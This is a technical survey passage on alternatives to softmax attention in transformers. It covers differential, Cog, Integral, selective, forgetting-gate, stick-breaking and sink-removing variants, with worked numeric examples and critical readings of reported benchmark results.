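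Subtraction can make two heads look different by removing a sink they share, so the comparison of maps needs some care. If two heads have rows of 0.8, 0.2, 0 and 0.8, 0, 0.2, their cosine similarity is 0.94. Subtracting 0.6 from the first token's weight in each row leaves 0.2, 0.2, 0 and 0.2, 0, 0.2, and the similarity drops to 0.5, although the heads pick out the same tokens as before. The comparison of outputs is better evidence, since sinks usually have short value vectors and contribute little to the outputs. Estimated importance is also spread more evenly over the heads of the differential model, which supports the same conclusion.

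A learnable λ seems to be the deciding factor in training. Kong and colleagues examined the curvature of the loss, which is how its slope changes as the parameters move. Where the curvature is negative, the loss bends downwards, and a lot of negative curvature can hinder early training. The differential model had much less negative curvature than the softmax model. When they fixed λ, most of that advantage disappeared, and the loss and gradients became less stable. *Differential Transformer* had found that the starting value of λ hardly matters, but λ could still change during those runs.

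### Cog Attention: a sign for every score

One can also get negative weights without a second map. Ang Lv and colleagues proposed Cog Attention in 2024, which computes softmax on the absolute values of the scores and then puts the signs back:

wⱼ = sign(sⱼ) · exp(|sⱼ|) / (exp(|s₁|) + … + exp(|sₙ|))

If all the scores are positive, as in the row for "loudly", Cog Attention gives the same weights as softmax. If the score of "bark" were −1.5 instead of 1.5, softmax would give the three tokens 0.85, 0.03 and 0.13, while Cog Attention would give 0.57, −0.35 and 0.09. Softmax nearly ignores a token with a strongly negative score, whereas Cog Attention subtracts it. The absolute values of Cog Attention's weights sum to one, but the weights themselves can sum to anything between −1 and 1.

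In Cog Attention, unlike in softmax, a token's weight jumps from negative to positive as its score crosses zero. Three tokens that all score −10 each get a weight of −1/3, whereas softmax would give them 1/3 each. If two tokens score 2 and 1.5, a third gets a weight of 0.08 when its score is just above zero and −0.08 when it is just below. An irrelevant token can therefore end up with a small weight of either sign, and its weight is exactly zero only if its score is. These small weights still add up in a long text.

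Lv and colleagues wanted to give heads more freedom and to prevent representational collapse, in which the vectors at different positions grow more alike in deep layers. A related symptom is an attention map whose rows largely repeat one another. The rank of a map measures how many independent patterns its rows contain. Kobyzev and colleagues compared ranks in models with 125 million parameters. In the last layer, Cog Attention had a higher rank than softmax on 58 per cent of the texts, and differential attention had a higher rank than softmax on 59 per cent, so neither had a large advantage there. In the second-to-last layer, the figures were 70 and 81 per cent.

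### Averaging scores instead of subtracting maps

Kobyzev and colleagues worry that subtraction removes too much. In their small models, the weight on the special token that opens every text was negative in 41 per cent of differential heads and 50 per cent of Cog heads, averaged over the layers. Earlier work had shown that models need such tokens. Xiao and colleagues, for example, made a model's predictions far worse by dropping the first four tokens of a book.

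This objection is weaker than it seems. A head that subtracts the first token's value vector still uses that token, and if the vector is short, whether the head adds or subtracts it makes little difference. Xiao and colleagues also ran their experiment on an already trained softmax model, which had learned to rely on its sinks. A model trained with negative weights from the start may not need sinks in the same way.

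The alternative that Kobyzev and colleagues propose, the Integral Transformer, cuts each query and key into S pieces, computes a score from each pair of pieces, averages the S scores and applies softmax once:

weights = softmax((score₁ + … + score_S) / S)

They treat the separate scores as noisy readings of the same quantity and average them, which should cancel the errors. Applying softmax to the averages then gives an ordinary softmax row, with positive weights that sum to one. They average before softmax so that a single extreme score does less damage. If one piece gives a token a score of 6 and three others give it 0, the average is 1.5, whose exponential is 4.5. Averaging the four exponentials instead would give about 102. When they averaged the finished softmax maps, a small model's average accuracy fell from 40.6 to 35.5 per cent.

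But an ordinary head already does nearly the same calculation. In the 125-million-parameter model, each query and key has 96 entries. An ordinary head multiplies them entry by entry, adds up the 96 products and divides by √96, or about 9.8. With eight pieces, an Integral head adds up 12 products in each piece, divides each sum by √12 and averages the eight results. The result is the sum of the same 96 products divided by 8 × √12, or about 27.7. As the formula stands, an Integral head is therefore an ordinary softmax head with its temperature raised by a factor of √8, or about 2.8, which training could undo by learning larger query and key weights. Position encoding may add another difference if the model applies it to each piece separately.

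Any benefit must come from changes like these, because an ordinary head's score already averages over the pieces. The entropy measurements fit this reading. Integral maps were more spread out than softmax maps at most layers, as one would expect from a higher temperature.

Kobyzev and colleagues trained all the designs from scratch on the same data and averaged their accuracy on eight standard tasks:

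| Model size and training data | Softmax | Cog | Differential | Integral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million parameters, 28 billion tokens | 39.8 | 40.3 | 40.5 | 41.2 |
| 1.2 billion parameters, 128 billion tokens | 47.2 | – | 47.6 | 48.9 |

The three alternatives replace softmax only in the upper half of the layers. In the small models, using them in every layer lowered the scores to 40.1, 40.3 and 40.6. *Differential Mamba* (Schneider, Zimerman and Nachmani, 2025), which applies subtraction to an architecture without softmax, suggests that lower layers need subtraction less because they capture shorter and simpler relations.

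The clearest result is the Integral model's 1.7-point lead over softmax at the larger size, but about half a point of that lead comes from MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which every model scored close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing. The differential model's 0.4-point lead is small enough to be due to chance.

Kobyzev and colleagues extended the models from 2,000 to 8,000 tokens without further training and tested them on 16 tasks with longer texts. The differential model did worse than softmax on 11 tasks, while the Integral model had the best score on 11, but nearly all the scores were below 20 out of 100. These results provide little evidence about models trained for long texts, such as those in *Differential Transformer*, but they show that subtraction alone doesn't make a model good at handling long texts.

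Kobyzev and colleagues also sorted tokens by type. In the larger models, softmax put the most weight on special tokens and punctuation, differential attention moved much of it to words, and the Integral model mostly fell in between. They infer that a model should keep some attention noise. The direction of the shift is clear, but its size isn't, because they applied softmax to the averages for the four types. Averages of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 would become about 0.38, 0.21, 0.21 and 0.21. The inference also rests on comparing whole architectures, which doesn't isolate the effect of the weight on punctuation from the effects of their other differences.

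### DEX keeps the softmax map

Training a differential model from scratch is expensive, so Kong and colleagues looked for a way to add the subtraction to a finished model. Splitting a trained head in two would destroy some of what it had learned. Their method, called DEX (for "differential extension"), leaves the softmax map as it is and changes the head's output O instead:

O′ = O − λ · O · W

Here W is a small learned matrix. Kong and colleagues apply this step to half of the heads in each layer, by default those with the highest entropy, on the theory that the model uses these least. If λ starts at zero, it stays there, so they first raise it on a fixed schedule and then let training adjust it. They also retrain the key, value and output matrices of the attention layers. The training uses 887 million tokens, less than 0.01 per cent of the original training data.

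DEX multiplies the head's output by a fixed matrix, without a second map or negative weights. Every token's value vector goes through the same change and keeps its own weight. The matrix can weaken or reverse part of what the head passes on, but it can't add one token and subtract another unless their value vectors already differ in the right way. Since the output matrix comes next, one could multiply the two matrices together after training and have an ordinary transformer again, whose softmax maps don't show this kind of subtraction.

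On eleven benchmarks, DEX raised the average score of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model from 60.2 to 64.2, while several standard fine-tuning methods reached at most 61.9 on the same training data. Most of this lead comes from one test, the Winograd Schema Challenge, which asks what a pronoun refers to. DEX scored 63.5 on it, and LoRA, a common light form of fine-tuning, scored 36.5. Kong and colleagues credit DEX's ability to model negative relevance for wrong candidates. But the two scores add up to exactly 100, as they would if one model answered "yes" to every question and the other "no". Without this test, DEX averages 64.3 and LoRA 64.4. For the smallest model, a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen, DEX and full fine-tuning both average 53.7 without it.

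The retrieval results are more promising. With eight planted facts and one question, the 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 66.9 to 78.3 per cent. However, the baseline was the original model, not one fine-tuned on the same texts.

Kong and colleagues also report that the model's "effective attention" to the answer rose from 0.06 to 0.19. Since DEX changes the output and not the weights, they had to find a row of weights that would produce the new output from the original value vectors. In a text of several thousand tokens, a row has far more weights than a value vector has entries, so many different rows would produce the same output. They mainly used the row with the smallest sum of squares. As a check, they also started from the softmax weights and adjusted them step by step. The two estimates agreed closely, but both are estimates of weights that the model never computes.

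## How can a later token remove an earlier one from view?

In every method so far, a token can ignore an earlier token, but it can't make later tokens ignore it as well. Selective attention, which Leviathan and colleagues at Google proposed in October 2024, adds this ability. (It shares little more than a name with selective self-attention, the temperature method of Zhang and colleagues.)

This might help with a program such as "y=7; x=1; x=3; z=5; x=?", where the answer is 3 because the second assignment to x replaces the first. A head that attends to assignments to x will give "x=1" and "x=3" similar scores, because they match the question equally well. The vectors at "x=1" can't show that the assignment is out of date, because a token in a language model can't attend to later ones. An ordinary transformer therefore has to use the tokens' positions or further layers to determine which assignment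 came last. With selective attention, "x=3" can lower the score that every later token gives to "x=1".

### From one head's scores to a mask

Selective attention needs no new parameters. In each layer, it takes the scores of one existing head and reuses them as a table S, whose entry Sᵢⱼ is the amount by which token i masks the earlier token j. Before using the table, it sets three kinds of entry to zero:

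- Negative entries, so that a token can lower the scores of earlier tokens but never raise them.
- The first column, so that no token can mask the marker at the start of the text.
- The diagonal, so that no token can mask itself.

It then adds up each column over the tokens so far, which gives a second table, F:

Fᵢⱼ = S₁ⱼ + S₂ⱼ + … + Sᵢⱼ

Finally, every head in the layer subtracts F from its own scores and applies softmax as usual:

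weights = softmax(scores − F)

Suppose "x=?" gives both assignments to x a score of 4 and the other two assignments a score of 0, and "x=3" has masked "x=1" by 5. If we treat each assignment as one token and leave out the start marker, the row for "x=?" changes as follows.

| | y=7 | x=1 | x=3 | z=5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Weight under ordinary softmax | 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.01 |
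| F | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Score minus F | 0 | −1 | 4 | 0 |
| Weight under selective attention | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.02 |

Subtracting 5 from a score divides its exponential by about 148, so a masked token keeps a small positive weight. The row still sums to one, so the weight that "x=1" loses goes to the other tokens. If later tokens mask nearly everything, most of the weight may end up on the start marker, which is already the usual attention sink.

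Masking is also permanent within a layer. S has no negative entries, so F can only grow as the text goes on. All the heads share the same F, so "x=1" is masked even in a head where it would still be useful, perhaps for reporting the variable's history. Other layers have their own S and F and may still attend to the token.

Selective attention can also avoid the dispersion that Veličković and colleagues proved for softmax, because their proof assumes that scores stay within fixed bounds. Each entry of S is bounded, but F sums more entries as the text gets longer, so the gap between a relevant token and the masked ones can keep growing. In the earlier row of 10,000 tokens, the relevant token had a lead of 5 and a weight of only 0.015. If later tokens had lowered each of the other scores by 5, its weight would be 0.69. This requires the model to mask the right tokens, which the formula does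 not ensure.

### Smaller attention layers and less memory

Leviathan and colleagues tested the method on variable assignment, which small transformers learned more readily with selective attention. Their main experiments used C4, a large collection of web text. Models with selective attention predicted this text about as well as ordinary transformers with roughly twice as many heads and parameters in their attention layers. Those ordinary transformers were less than twice as large overall, because a large share of a transformer's parameters is in the feedforward layers, which were not doubled. Gains on downstream benchmarks were small.

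The memory savings are more striking. When a model generates text, it normally stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens. With selective attention, a layer can store a limited number and drop the token with the largest F whenever it runs out of room. A dropped token can't become important to that layer again, because F never decreases. Leviathan and colleagues measured how far they could shrink the memory of models with about 100 million parameters before perplexity rose to that of an ordinary transformer. They also trained versions with an extra loss term that penalises the model for leaving tokens unmasked.

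| Context length | 512 | 1,024 | 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory saved, ordinary loss | 5 times | 7 times | 8 times |
| Memory saved, with the extra term | 16 times | 25 times | 47 times |
| Average tokens kept per layer, with the extra term | 32 | 41 | 44 |

The last row, which is the context length divided by the saving, suggests that a layer needs only about forty tokens to predict web text at these lengths, and that the number grows slowly. Without the extra term, the same division gives about 100, 150 and 260 tokens, which means that much of the saving comes from training the model to discard tokens rather than from selective attention alone.

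Equal perplexity doesn't guarantee equal recall, as the entmax models showed. A fact that matters once, thousands of tokens later, is the kind of fact a model might mask too early, and the mistake would barely change average perplexity.

Leviathan and colleagues tested models with between 34 million and 1.1 billion parameters, so their results don't show whether larger models benefit as much. Larger models may benefit less because they have more heads and layers that can detect outdated tokens without the added mechanism. As of October 2026, no replication at a larger scale appears to have come out.

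*First Passage Attention* (2026), a paper on a rival method, includes a small independent comparison that retrained selective attention in one-layer models on several artificial tasks. Selective attention succeeded in at least 13 of 15 training runs on each of three tasks and in none on three others. These runs used a modified gradient to keep the masking from shutting off early in training. The masking can shut off because a negative entry of S is set to zero and then passes no gradient back, much like a score below the threshold in entmax. The paper also trained language models with 110 million parameters, but only one of each kind, and they are too small to settle the question of scale.

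One failure was on sequences of "push" and "pop" instructions, where "push" adds an item to a stack and "pop" removes the latest one. One-layer models didn't learn this task with either softmax or selective attention, probably because selective attention computes all of S before it masks anything. The item a "pop" should remove depends on which items earlier "pops" removed, and a single layer doesn't yet have that information when it computes S.

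### Reading F as a second map

An attention map shows where a token's weight went, but not why a weight is low. The earlier token may never have been relevant, or it may have been relevant until a later one replaced it. F distinguishes these cases. In the example, "y=7" and "x=1" both have low weights in the row for "x=?", but only "x=1" has a large entry in F. F also shows which token did the masking, because subtracting the row above from any row of F gives the corresponding row of S. The 5 first appears in the row for "x=3", so "x=3" masked "x=1".

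There are also fewer of these maps to read, because all the heads in a layer share one F. For a given text, a model with 28 layers of 24 heads would have 28 of these maps alongside its 672 attention maps.

Leviathan and colleagues examined F in trained models and found that when the tokeniser splits a name into several pieces, the last piece tends to mask the earlier ones. If "Hemingway" is split into "Hem", "ing" and "way", for instance, the position of "way" can hold information about the whole name, so there is little need for later tokens to attend to "Hem". Layers differ in how they mask, and these differences are stable from one text to another, so one can save memory by fixing in advance how many tokens each layer should keep.

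A large entry in F does not necessarily mean that the model has discarded the token's content. In the name example, a large entry for "Hem" means that later tokens will hardly read that position in that layer, but the information from "Hem" may well survive at the position of "way", where it can affect everything that follows. A large entry may also make no difference, if the token's score was already so low that no head would have read it.

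Leviathan and colleagues display these patterns but report no experiment that edits them. The closest is the pruning test, which deletes tokens with large F and shows that the model doesn't need them to predict well. But an F of 10 already divides a token's exponential by about 22,000, so deleting the token would change little even if masking it had been a mistake. A more direct test would set the entry for "x=3" masking "x=1" back to zero and check whether the model becomes more likely to answer 1. Repeating this over many texts, and comparing the results with edits to randomly chosen entries, would show whether the tokens that F marks as replaced would otherwise have misled the model.

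### The Forgetting Transformer lowers everything that came before

A cheaper way for a token to affect later rows is to fade the whole of the earlier text at once. Lin, He and colleagues (2025), in *Forgetting Transformer*, borrowed this idea from recurrent networks, which read a text while updating a summary of fixed size and use a "forget gate" to decide how much of the old summary to keep. In their version, each head computes a gate for every token t:

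fₜ = sigmoid(w · xₜ + b)

Here xₜ is the token's vector, w and b are learned, and the gate lies between 0 and 1. When token i reads an earlier token j, the head multiplies the exponential of the score by all the gates after j, up to and including the gate of i. This is the same as adding their logarithms to the score:

weights = softmax(scoreᵢⱼ + log fⱼ₊₁ + … + log fᵢ)

A gate of 1 leaves the exponentials of all earlier tokens unchanged, and a gate of 0.01 cuts them to a hundredth. If every gate in a head has the same fixed value, the formula becomes ALiBi, the distance penalty that works well with entmax. The penalty of 0.5 per token used earlier corresponds to a gate of 0.61. With learned gates, the head can keep almost all earlier tokens through a long passage and then drop them at a boundary, such as the start of an unrelated document.

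However, the gate lowers the scores of all earlier tokens by the same amount. To lower the score of "x=1" by 5, "x=3" would need a gate of about 0.007, which would also lower the score of "y=7" by 5. In a head with the scores used above, a later question about y would then put a weight of only 0.15 on "y=7", even though nothing has replaced that assignment. A model can avoid this by using gates closer to 1 or by relying on heads that forget less for such questions.

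Lin and colleagues trained models with 760 million parameters on about 48 billion tokens, in texts of 16,384 tokens. They tried the gate in a design based on Llama and in an improved one they call Pro, which adds several components from recurrent networks. In both designs, the model with forget gates predicted long texts better than the ordinary transformer, and it needed no position encoding. It also found a planted sentence almost perfectly anywhere within the training length, even though a mechanism that favours recent tokens could easily lose old facts.

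The results on other tasks were closer. With the Pro design, average accuracy on ten short tasks was 50.9 per cent with forget gates and 50.4 without. The difference on single tasks ranged from 9 points better to 14 points worse, so half a point on average means little. On 14 tasks with long texts, the gated Pro model did better on nine and worse on five, and Lin and colleagues describe the two models as on a par.

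The forget gate's advantage in predicting text grew with longer training texts and shrank with larger models. The researchers suggest that larger models already handle long contexts better and so have less need to forget. In a smaller experiment with texts of only 2,048 tokens, adding the gate to the Llama design helped only on texts longer than those in training. It is therefore uncertain whether forget gates would still help at larger scales. The same is true of selective attention, but for forget gates there is already a trend towards smaller gains.

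In a text of 4,000 tokens, one head's attention map has about 8 million entries, but the head's decay depends on just 4,000 gates. Plotting the gates along the text shows where the head reduces the weight of earlier tokens. Lin and colleagues show one head that decays quickly and attends to nearby tokens, and another that decays slowly and attends across the whole text. Both maps are so sparse that the plots include only weights above 0.1, though there are no plots of an ordinary transformer for comparison. The gates also explain less than F can, because each gate shows when the head reduced the weight of earlier tokens but applies equally to all of them.

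As with selective attention, skipping what the model has faded out saves computation. *Adaptive Computation Pruning for the Forgetting Transformer* (2025) skips pairs of tokens whose decay is strong enough to make the weight negligible, which sped up training without making the models worse. The gates work well with fast attention programs, which need only a running total of the gates' logarithms. Lin and colleagues point out that selective attention, by contrast, has to add up transformed scores, which may not be compatible with FlashAttention.

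### Stick-breaking gives the latest match first claim

In the variable example, the real rule is to take the most recent match. Stick-breaking attention builds that rule into the weights. Each token starts with a stick of length 1 and works backwards through the text, breaking off a piece for every earlier token. The score of token k determines the fraction βₖ = sigmoid(sₖ) of the remaining stick that it receives. When token i reads token j, the weight is therefore

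wⱼ = βⱼ × (1 − βⱼ₊₁) × (1 − βⱼ₊₂) × … × (1 − βᵢ₋₁)

Several groups had already used this process in neural networks, for example in *ModuleFormer* (2023), a language model built from interchangeable modules. *Scaling Stick-Breaking Attention* (Tan, Courville and colleagues, 2024) presented a fast program for it and compared it with softmax in much larger models.

The absolute size of a score matters here, unlike in softmax. A token with a score of 0 gets half of the remaining stick, so a token that should be ignored needs a clearly negative score. Suppose the matching assignments score 4, which gives a β of 0.982, and the others score −4, which gives 0.018. Reading backwards from "x=?", "z=5" gets 0.018 of the stick. Then "x=3" gets 98.2 per cent of what remains, a weight of 0.96, and "x=1" gets 98.2 per cent of what is left after that, or 0.017. "x=1" has the same score as "x=3" but gets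 much less weight because it comes earlier in the sequence.

The next table compares the methods on this question and on a question about y. For the first three methods, matching assignments score 4 and the others score 0. Selective attention again lowers the score of "x=1" by 5, and the Forgetting Transformer lowers every score before "x=3" by 5.

| Method | Weight on "x=3" when the question is x | Weight on "y=7" when the question is y |
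|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.49 | 0.95 |
| Selective attention | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Forgetting Transformer | 0.98 | 0.15 |
| Stick-breaking attention | 0.96 | 0.93 |

Stick-breaking handles both questions because the reading token determines what counts as a match. When the question is about y, the assignments to x score low and block very little. Under selective attention, "x=1" stays masked whatever the later question is. That works for finding the current value of x after it changes, but it would hide the answer if someone asked for the first value.

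Because the stick is broken from the most recent token backward, adding text at the start, even a high-scoring token, doesn't change the weights on the tokens after it. A low weight can mean either that the token scored low or that later tokens had already used up most of the stick. The attention map alone doesn't show which, but the table of β values does, since "x=1" has a β of 0.982 and a weight of only 0.017. The weights in a row can also add up to less than one, because some of the stick may be left over at the start of the text.

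Tan and colleagues tested the method on a harder version of the variable task, in which variables are repeatedly queried and reassigned. In two-layer models with one head per layer, softmax with rotary encoding handled up to 128 variables and stick-breaking handled 192, the largest number tested. They also plotted the attention maps of smaller models on one example. At the third query for a variable, the softmax model attended to the variable's original value, while the stick-breaking model attended to the latest one.

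They then trained full language models on a trillion tokens:

| | Softmax, 1 billion parameters | Stick-breaking, 1 billion | Softmax, 3 billion | Stick-breaking, 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average on eight short tasks | 58.8 | 59.5 | 63.3 | 64.1 |
| Perplexity on Wikipedia text | 13.8 | 13.4 | 11.3 | 10.8 |
| MMLU, no examples in the prompt | 25.7 | 28.4 | 46.1 | 50.8 |
| MMLU, five examples | 25.2 | 29.3 | 49.1 | 52.9 |

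The gains are modest but hold at both sizes. The 3-billion-parameter model's result on a test of school mathematics depended on the prompt. It scored 42.3 with five examples, against 44.1 for softmax, and 49.7 with eight examples that spelled out the reasoning, against 44.2 for softmax.

Tan and colleagues then trained a mixture-of-experts model with 28.6 billion parameters, about 6 billion of them active for each token. After 3 trillion tokens of training, it averaged 69.6 on eight benchmarks, compared with 68.6 for softmax. This test is far larger than any that selective attention or forget gates have had from their inventors. But the larger stick-breaking model also had a learned vector to fill in for leftover weight and an extra normalisation step in each head, so the one-point lead may not come from stick-breaking alone. Their program was also slower than FlashAttention-2. At 1 billion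 parameters, it trained on 21 billion tokens a day, 29 per cent fewer.

A stick-breaking model trained on texts of 2,048 tokens kept improving its predictions as texts grew to 16,384 tokens, while most of the position encodings that Tan and colleagues compared it with got worse. *ModuleFormer* notes that such a model could in principle process a text of any length, because it has no position encoding to limit the length.

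Irrelevant tokens can use up most of the stick even if each takes only a small piece. If each takes 0.018 of what remains, 16 per cent of the stick is left after 100 tokens and about 0.01 per cent after 500. With fixed scores, this form of attention noise is worse than softmax's, because the weight on a distant token shrinks exponentially with the number of irrelevant tokens in between. A model can prevent this by scoring irrelevant tokens much lower. At a score of −10, 64 per cent of the stick would remain after 10,000 of them. But training on short texts does little to push scores that low.

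*Latest Exact Match Attention* (2026) tested this explanation by changing the weights. It used three stick-breaking models that had learned to recall values from lists of eight pairs. With 512 pairs, two of them were still right at least 94 per cent of the time, but the third was right only 6 per cent of the time. With 4,096 pairs, their accuracy was 0, 23 and 9 per cent. Setting every β below 0.1 to zero, without further training, brought all three above 90 per cent at that length. Raising the cut-off to 0.3 substantially reduced accuracy, presumably because it also removed pieces the models needed.

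## What happens when a head is allowed to attend to nothing?

Softmax attention has to distribute all of its weight among the tokens, whereas stick-breaking attention can leave some unassigned. A softmax head with nothing relevant to attend to therefore usually puts most of its weight on an attention sink. Since 2023, researchers have changed the attention formula in several ways so that a head can attend to nothing, and OpenAI and Alibaba have built two of these changes into released models. The first column of the attention map, where the sink appears, usually fades with these changes. It is less clear whether attention to the remaining tokens gets sharper.

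### Why the weight collects on the first token

Xiao and colleagues attribute the sink's position to the fact that every later token can attend to the first one, while only a few can attend to a token near the end. This makes the first token the easiest place for training to send unneeded weight. The sink can also cover several tokens. When Llama-2-7B kept 4,096 tokens in memory, its perplexity was 11.88 if these included only the first token of the text, 10.51 with the first two and 9.59 with the first four. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to the way developers cut training data into pieces, which put a more or less random token at the start of each piece. When they trained a small model with the same learned token at the start of every text, it needed only that token as a sink.

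Gu and colleagues traced how the first token attracts attention weight in LLaMA3-8B. This token can attend only to itself, so its vector never mixes with others, and in the early layers a few of the vector's entries, known as massive activations, grow enormous. Each attention layer first rescales every token's vector to a standard size, which keeps the enormous entries large and shrinks the rest. As a result, the first token's key has a distinct direction, close to that of most queries. The key is shorter than the others, but the small angle between it and those queries still gives it the highest score. The first token's value vector is also short, so the head adds little to the token attending to it.

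If that explanation is right, the sink should vanish when a text repeats a single token, because every position then has the same vector and none should draw more weight than the others. In LLaMA3-8B, where nearly every head has a sink on ordinary text, Gu and colleagues found sinks in 91 per cent of heads on random tokens and in none on a repeated token. GPT-2 XL still had sinks in 62 per cent of heads on repeated tokens, but it adds a different vector at each position, so its positions are never identical.

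Their most direct evidence that the sum-to-one rule causes sinks comes from models with about 60 million parameters. They replaced softmax's exponential with a sigmoid and trained two versions, one that divided each row of attention weights by its total and one that didn't. To compare sinks, they rescaled the second version's rows to sum to one after training.

| Attention function | Heads with a sink | Loss |
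|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 18.2% | 3.73 |
| Sigmoid, divided by the row's total | 30.2% | 3.74 |
| Sigmoid, not divided | 0.4% | 3.70 |

The two sigmoid models differ only in whether they use the division, and only the one with division has sinks. At 1 billion parameters, undivided sigmoid attention reduced the share of heads with a sink from 45.1 to 2.5 per cent, though its loss was slightly higher than softmax's (3.10 against 3.07). Other factors may still strengthen a sink once it exists, such as training's tendency to concentrate softmax weights, which Varre and colleagues described.

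Massive activations commonly produce sinks, but sinks can also form without them. Gu and colleagues gave each head an extra learned key with a value vector of zero. 73 per cent of heads then put a large weight on the extra key, none had a sink on the first token, and the massive activations disappeared. Heads used the extra key only while it added little to their output. When its value vector had a fixed length of 20 instead, only 1.5 per cent of heads relied on it, and the first token became a sink again in 26 per cent.

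### Sinks may keep tokens from blending together

*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) argues that sinks are useful for more than absorbing unneeded attention. Each attention layer mixes information between tokens, and after many layers the tokens' vectors can become too similar for the model to tell apart. A sink with a short value vector slows this down, because the attention weight it takes adds almost nothing to the output.

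Barbero and colleagues derive a limit on how far a change in one token can spread. The limit adds up all the routes from that token to another, and the strength of each route is the product of the attention weights along it. Suppose a model has one head per layer and a sink takes 0.8 of every row. The other tokens then share 0.2, and the routes that pass between ordinary tokens in three successive layers have a combined strength of 0.2³, or 0.008, instead of 1. (Each layer also carries a token's own vector forward unchanged, which this example leaves out.)

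If sinks limit mixing, deeper models and models trained on longer texts should need more of them. Barbero and colleagues trained models with about 120 million parameters on the same number of tokens but varied the length of the texts. Almost no heads developed sinks with 128-token texts, and many did with longer texts, although all the models reached similar losses. In the Llama 3.1 family, the share of heads that gave the first token more than 0.8 of their weight was 46 per cent at 8 billion parameters, 73 per cent at 70 billion and 78 per cent at 405 billion. Both trends fit the argument, but they would also appear if bigger models had more specialised heads, each inactive most of the time.

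Barbero and colleagues also changed one word of a prompt, such as "greatest" to "best", and tracked the effect through Gemma 7B. The change spread much further when they removed the special token that marks the start of the text. But removing that token can also break a model that always had it in training. In one of their own small models, it raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56. The Gemma experiment therefore doesn't show whether the change spread further because the sink was gone or because the model was damaged more generally.

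An attention sink lets a head do nothing when its trigger is absent, as one head in Gemma's first layer shows. The head attends sharply to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe. Otherwise it attends to the sink, here the start marker, which has the shortest value vector in the example. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) makes the stronger claim that softmax models need sinks for tasks in which a head should act only on a trigger.

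The two accounts are compatible. A deep model may well need heads that do almost nothing most of the time, and with softmax they do this by attending to a sink. Whether removing the sink harms the model then depends on what replaces it.

### One more term in the denominator

The smallest change to the formula is an extra term in the total that softmax divides by:

wⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / (exp(c) + exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₙ))

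Evan Miller's 2023 essay *Attention Is Off By One* proposed this with c = 0, which adds 1 to the softmax denominator. Suppose ten tokens all score −3. Each exponential is 0.0498, and together they make 0.498. Softmax divides by 0.498 and gives each token 0.1, while softmax-plus-one divides by 1.498 and gives each 0.033, so the row sum falls from 1 to about 0.33. If the ten tokens all scored 3, the row sum would be 0.995. A head can therefore reduce its total attention by lowering all its scores equally, which has no effect under softmax.

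In gpt-oss, the open-weight models that OpenAI released in 2025, each head learns its own c. A head with c = 2 would give the ten tokens a total of 0.06, and one with c = −2 would give them 0.79. A head that is rarely needed can learn a high c and give the tokens little attention unless one of them scores well above c.

The extra term works like an invisible token with a score of c and a value vector of zero. Gu and colleagues tested a more flexible version, an additional key whose score depends on the query and can therefore differ from row to row. They found that with this key, most heads still put a large share of their weight on a sink that contributes nothing, but the sink no longer appears as a column in the map.

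A fixed score of zero seems to be too rigid. Xiao and colleagues trained models with 160 million parameters and tested them on a book with 1,024 tokens in memory:

| Perplexity, by initial tokens kept | None | 1 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 27.87 | 18.49 | 18.05 | 18.05 |
| Softmax-plus-one | 29,214 | 19.90 | 18.27 | 18.01 |
| Softmax with a learned first token | 1,235 | 18.01 | 18.01 | 18.02 |

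The softmax-plus-one model still depended on the first few tokens, and it did far worse than the ordinary model when they were removed. The model with the learned token, which has a key that queries can match to different degrees, no longer needed the first few tokens.

Softmax-plus-one also makes it harder for a head to attend to nothing as the number of tokens grows. If the number of tokens scoring −3 rises from ten to 1,000, their exponentials add up to 49.8 and the row sum rises from 0.33 to 0.98, even though no token has become more relevant. Every score would have to fall by another 4.6 to bring the sum back to 0.33. A learned c has the same weakness because it stays fixed after training while the number of tokens varies.

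### Weights that don't compete

Sigmoid attention drops the shared total and computes each weight from its own score. Raising the score of one token then takes nothing from the others, and a row can sum to almost zero or to far more than one. The second possibility is a problem at the start of training, when scores are close to zero. The sigmoid of zero is 0.5, so 1,000 tokens would have a combined weight of about 500. In *Theory, Analysis, and Best Practices for Sigmoid Self-Attention* (2024), Ramapuram and colleagues therefore add a bias of −ln n to every score, where n is the length of the text:

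wⱼ = sigmoid(sⱼ − ln n)

With the bias, a token with a score of zero gets a weight of 1/(n + 1), and the row initially sums to just below 1. The bias isn't always essential, since Gu and colleagues used a formula without one and their models trained well.

ReLU attention, which Wortsman and colleagues tested in image models in 2023, replaces negative scores with zero and divides by the length:

wⱼ = max(0, sⱼ) / n

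Here the division keeps the row from growing with the text, but it doesn't make the weights sum to one.

These corrections for length bring back some of softmax's dilution. In the earlier row of 10,000 tokens, with one token at 5 and the rest at 0, sigmoid attention with the bias gives the relevant token a weight of 0.015, almost the same as under softmax, and the other tokens' weights still add up to 1. ReLU attention gives the irrelevant tokens zero weight, which makes the map sparse, but the relevant token gets only 0.0005, which later layers would have to amplify.

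### Softpick and the terms it can't drop

Softpick combines exact zeros with a shared denominator. Zuhri and colleagues, who proposed it in 2025, subtract 1 from each exponential, so that a score of zero becomes the dividing line:

wⱼ = max(0, exp(sⱼ) − 1) / (|exp(s₁) − 1| + … + |exp(sₙ) − 1|)

A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. Any token with a negative score gets a weight of exactly zero, so if all ten tokens score −3, the whole row is zero. The row for "loudly", whose scores are all positive, becomes 0.64, 0.35 and 0.01. Zuhri and colleagues reported that their models had sparse attention maps, with no attention sinks or massive activations.

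The softpick paper also reports that the method did worse relative to softmax in larger models, and it gives "underscoring" as one cause. Tokens with negative scores get no weight, but they still enlarge the denominator. If one token scores 5 and the others score −3, softpick gives the high-scoring token a weight of 0.61 in a row of 100 tokens and 0.015 in a row of 10,000. With the same scores, softmax would give it 0.97 and 0.23. The softpick map shows a single nonzero entry in both rows, but in the longer row that entry is almost too small to matter.

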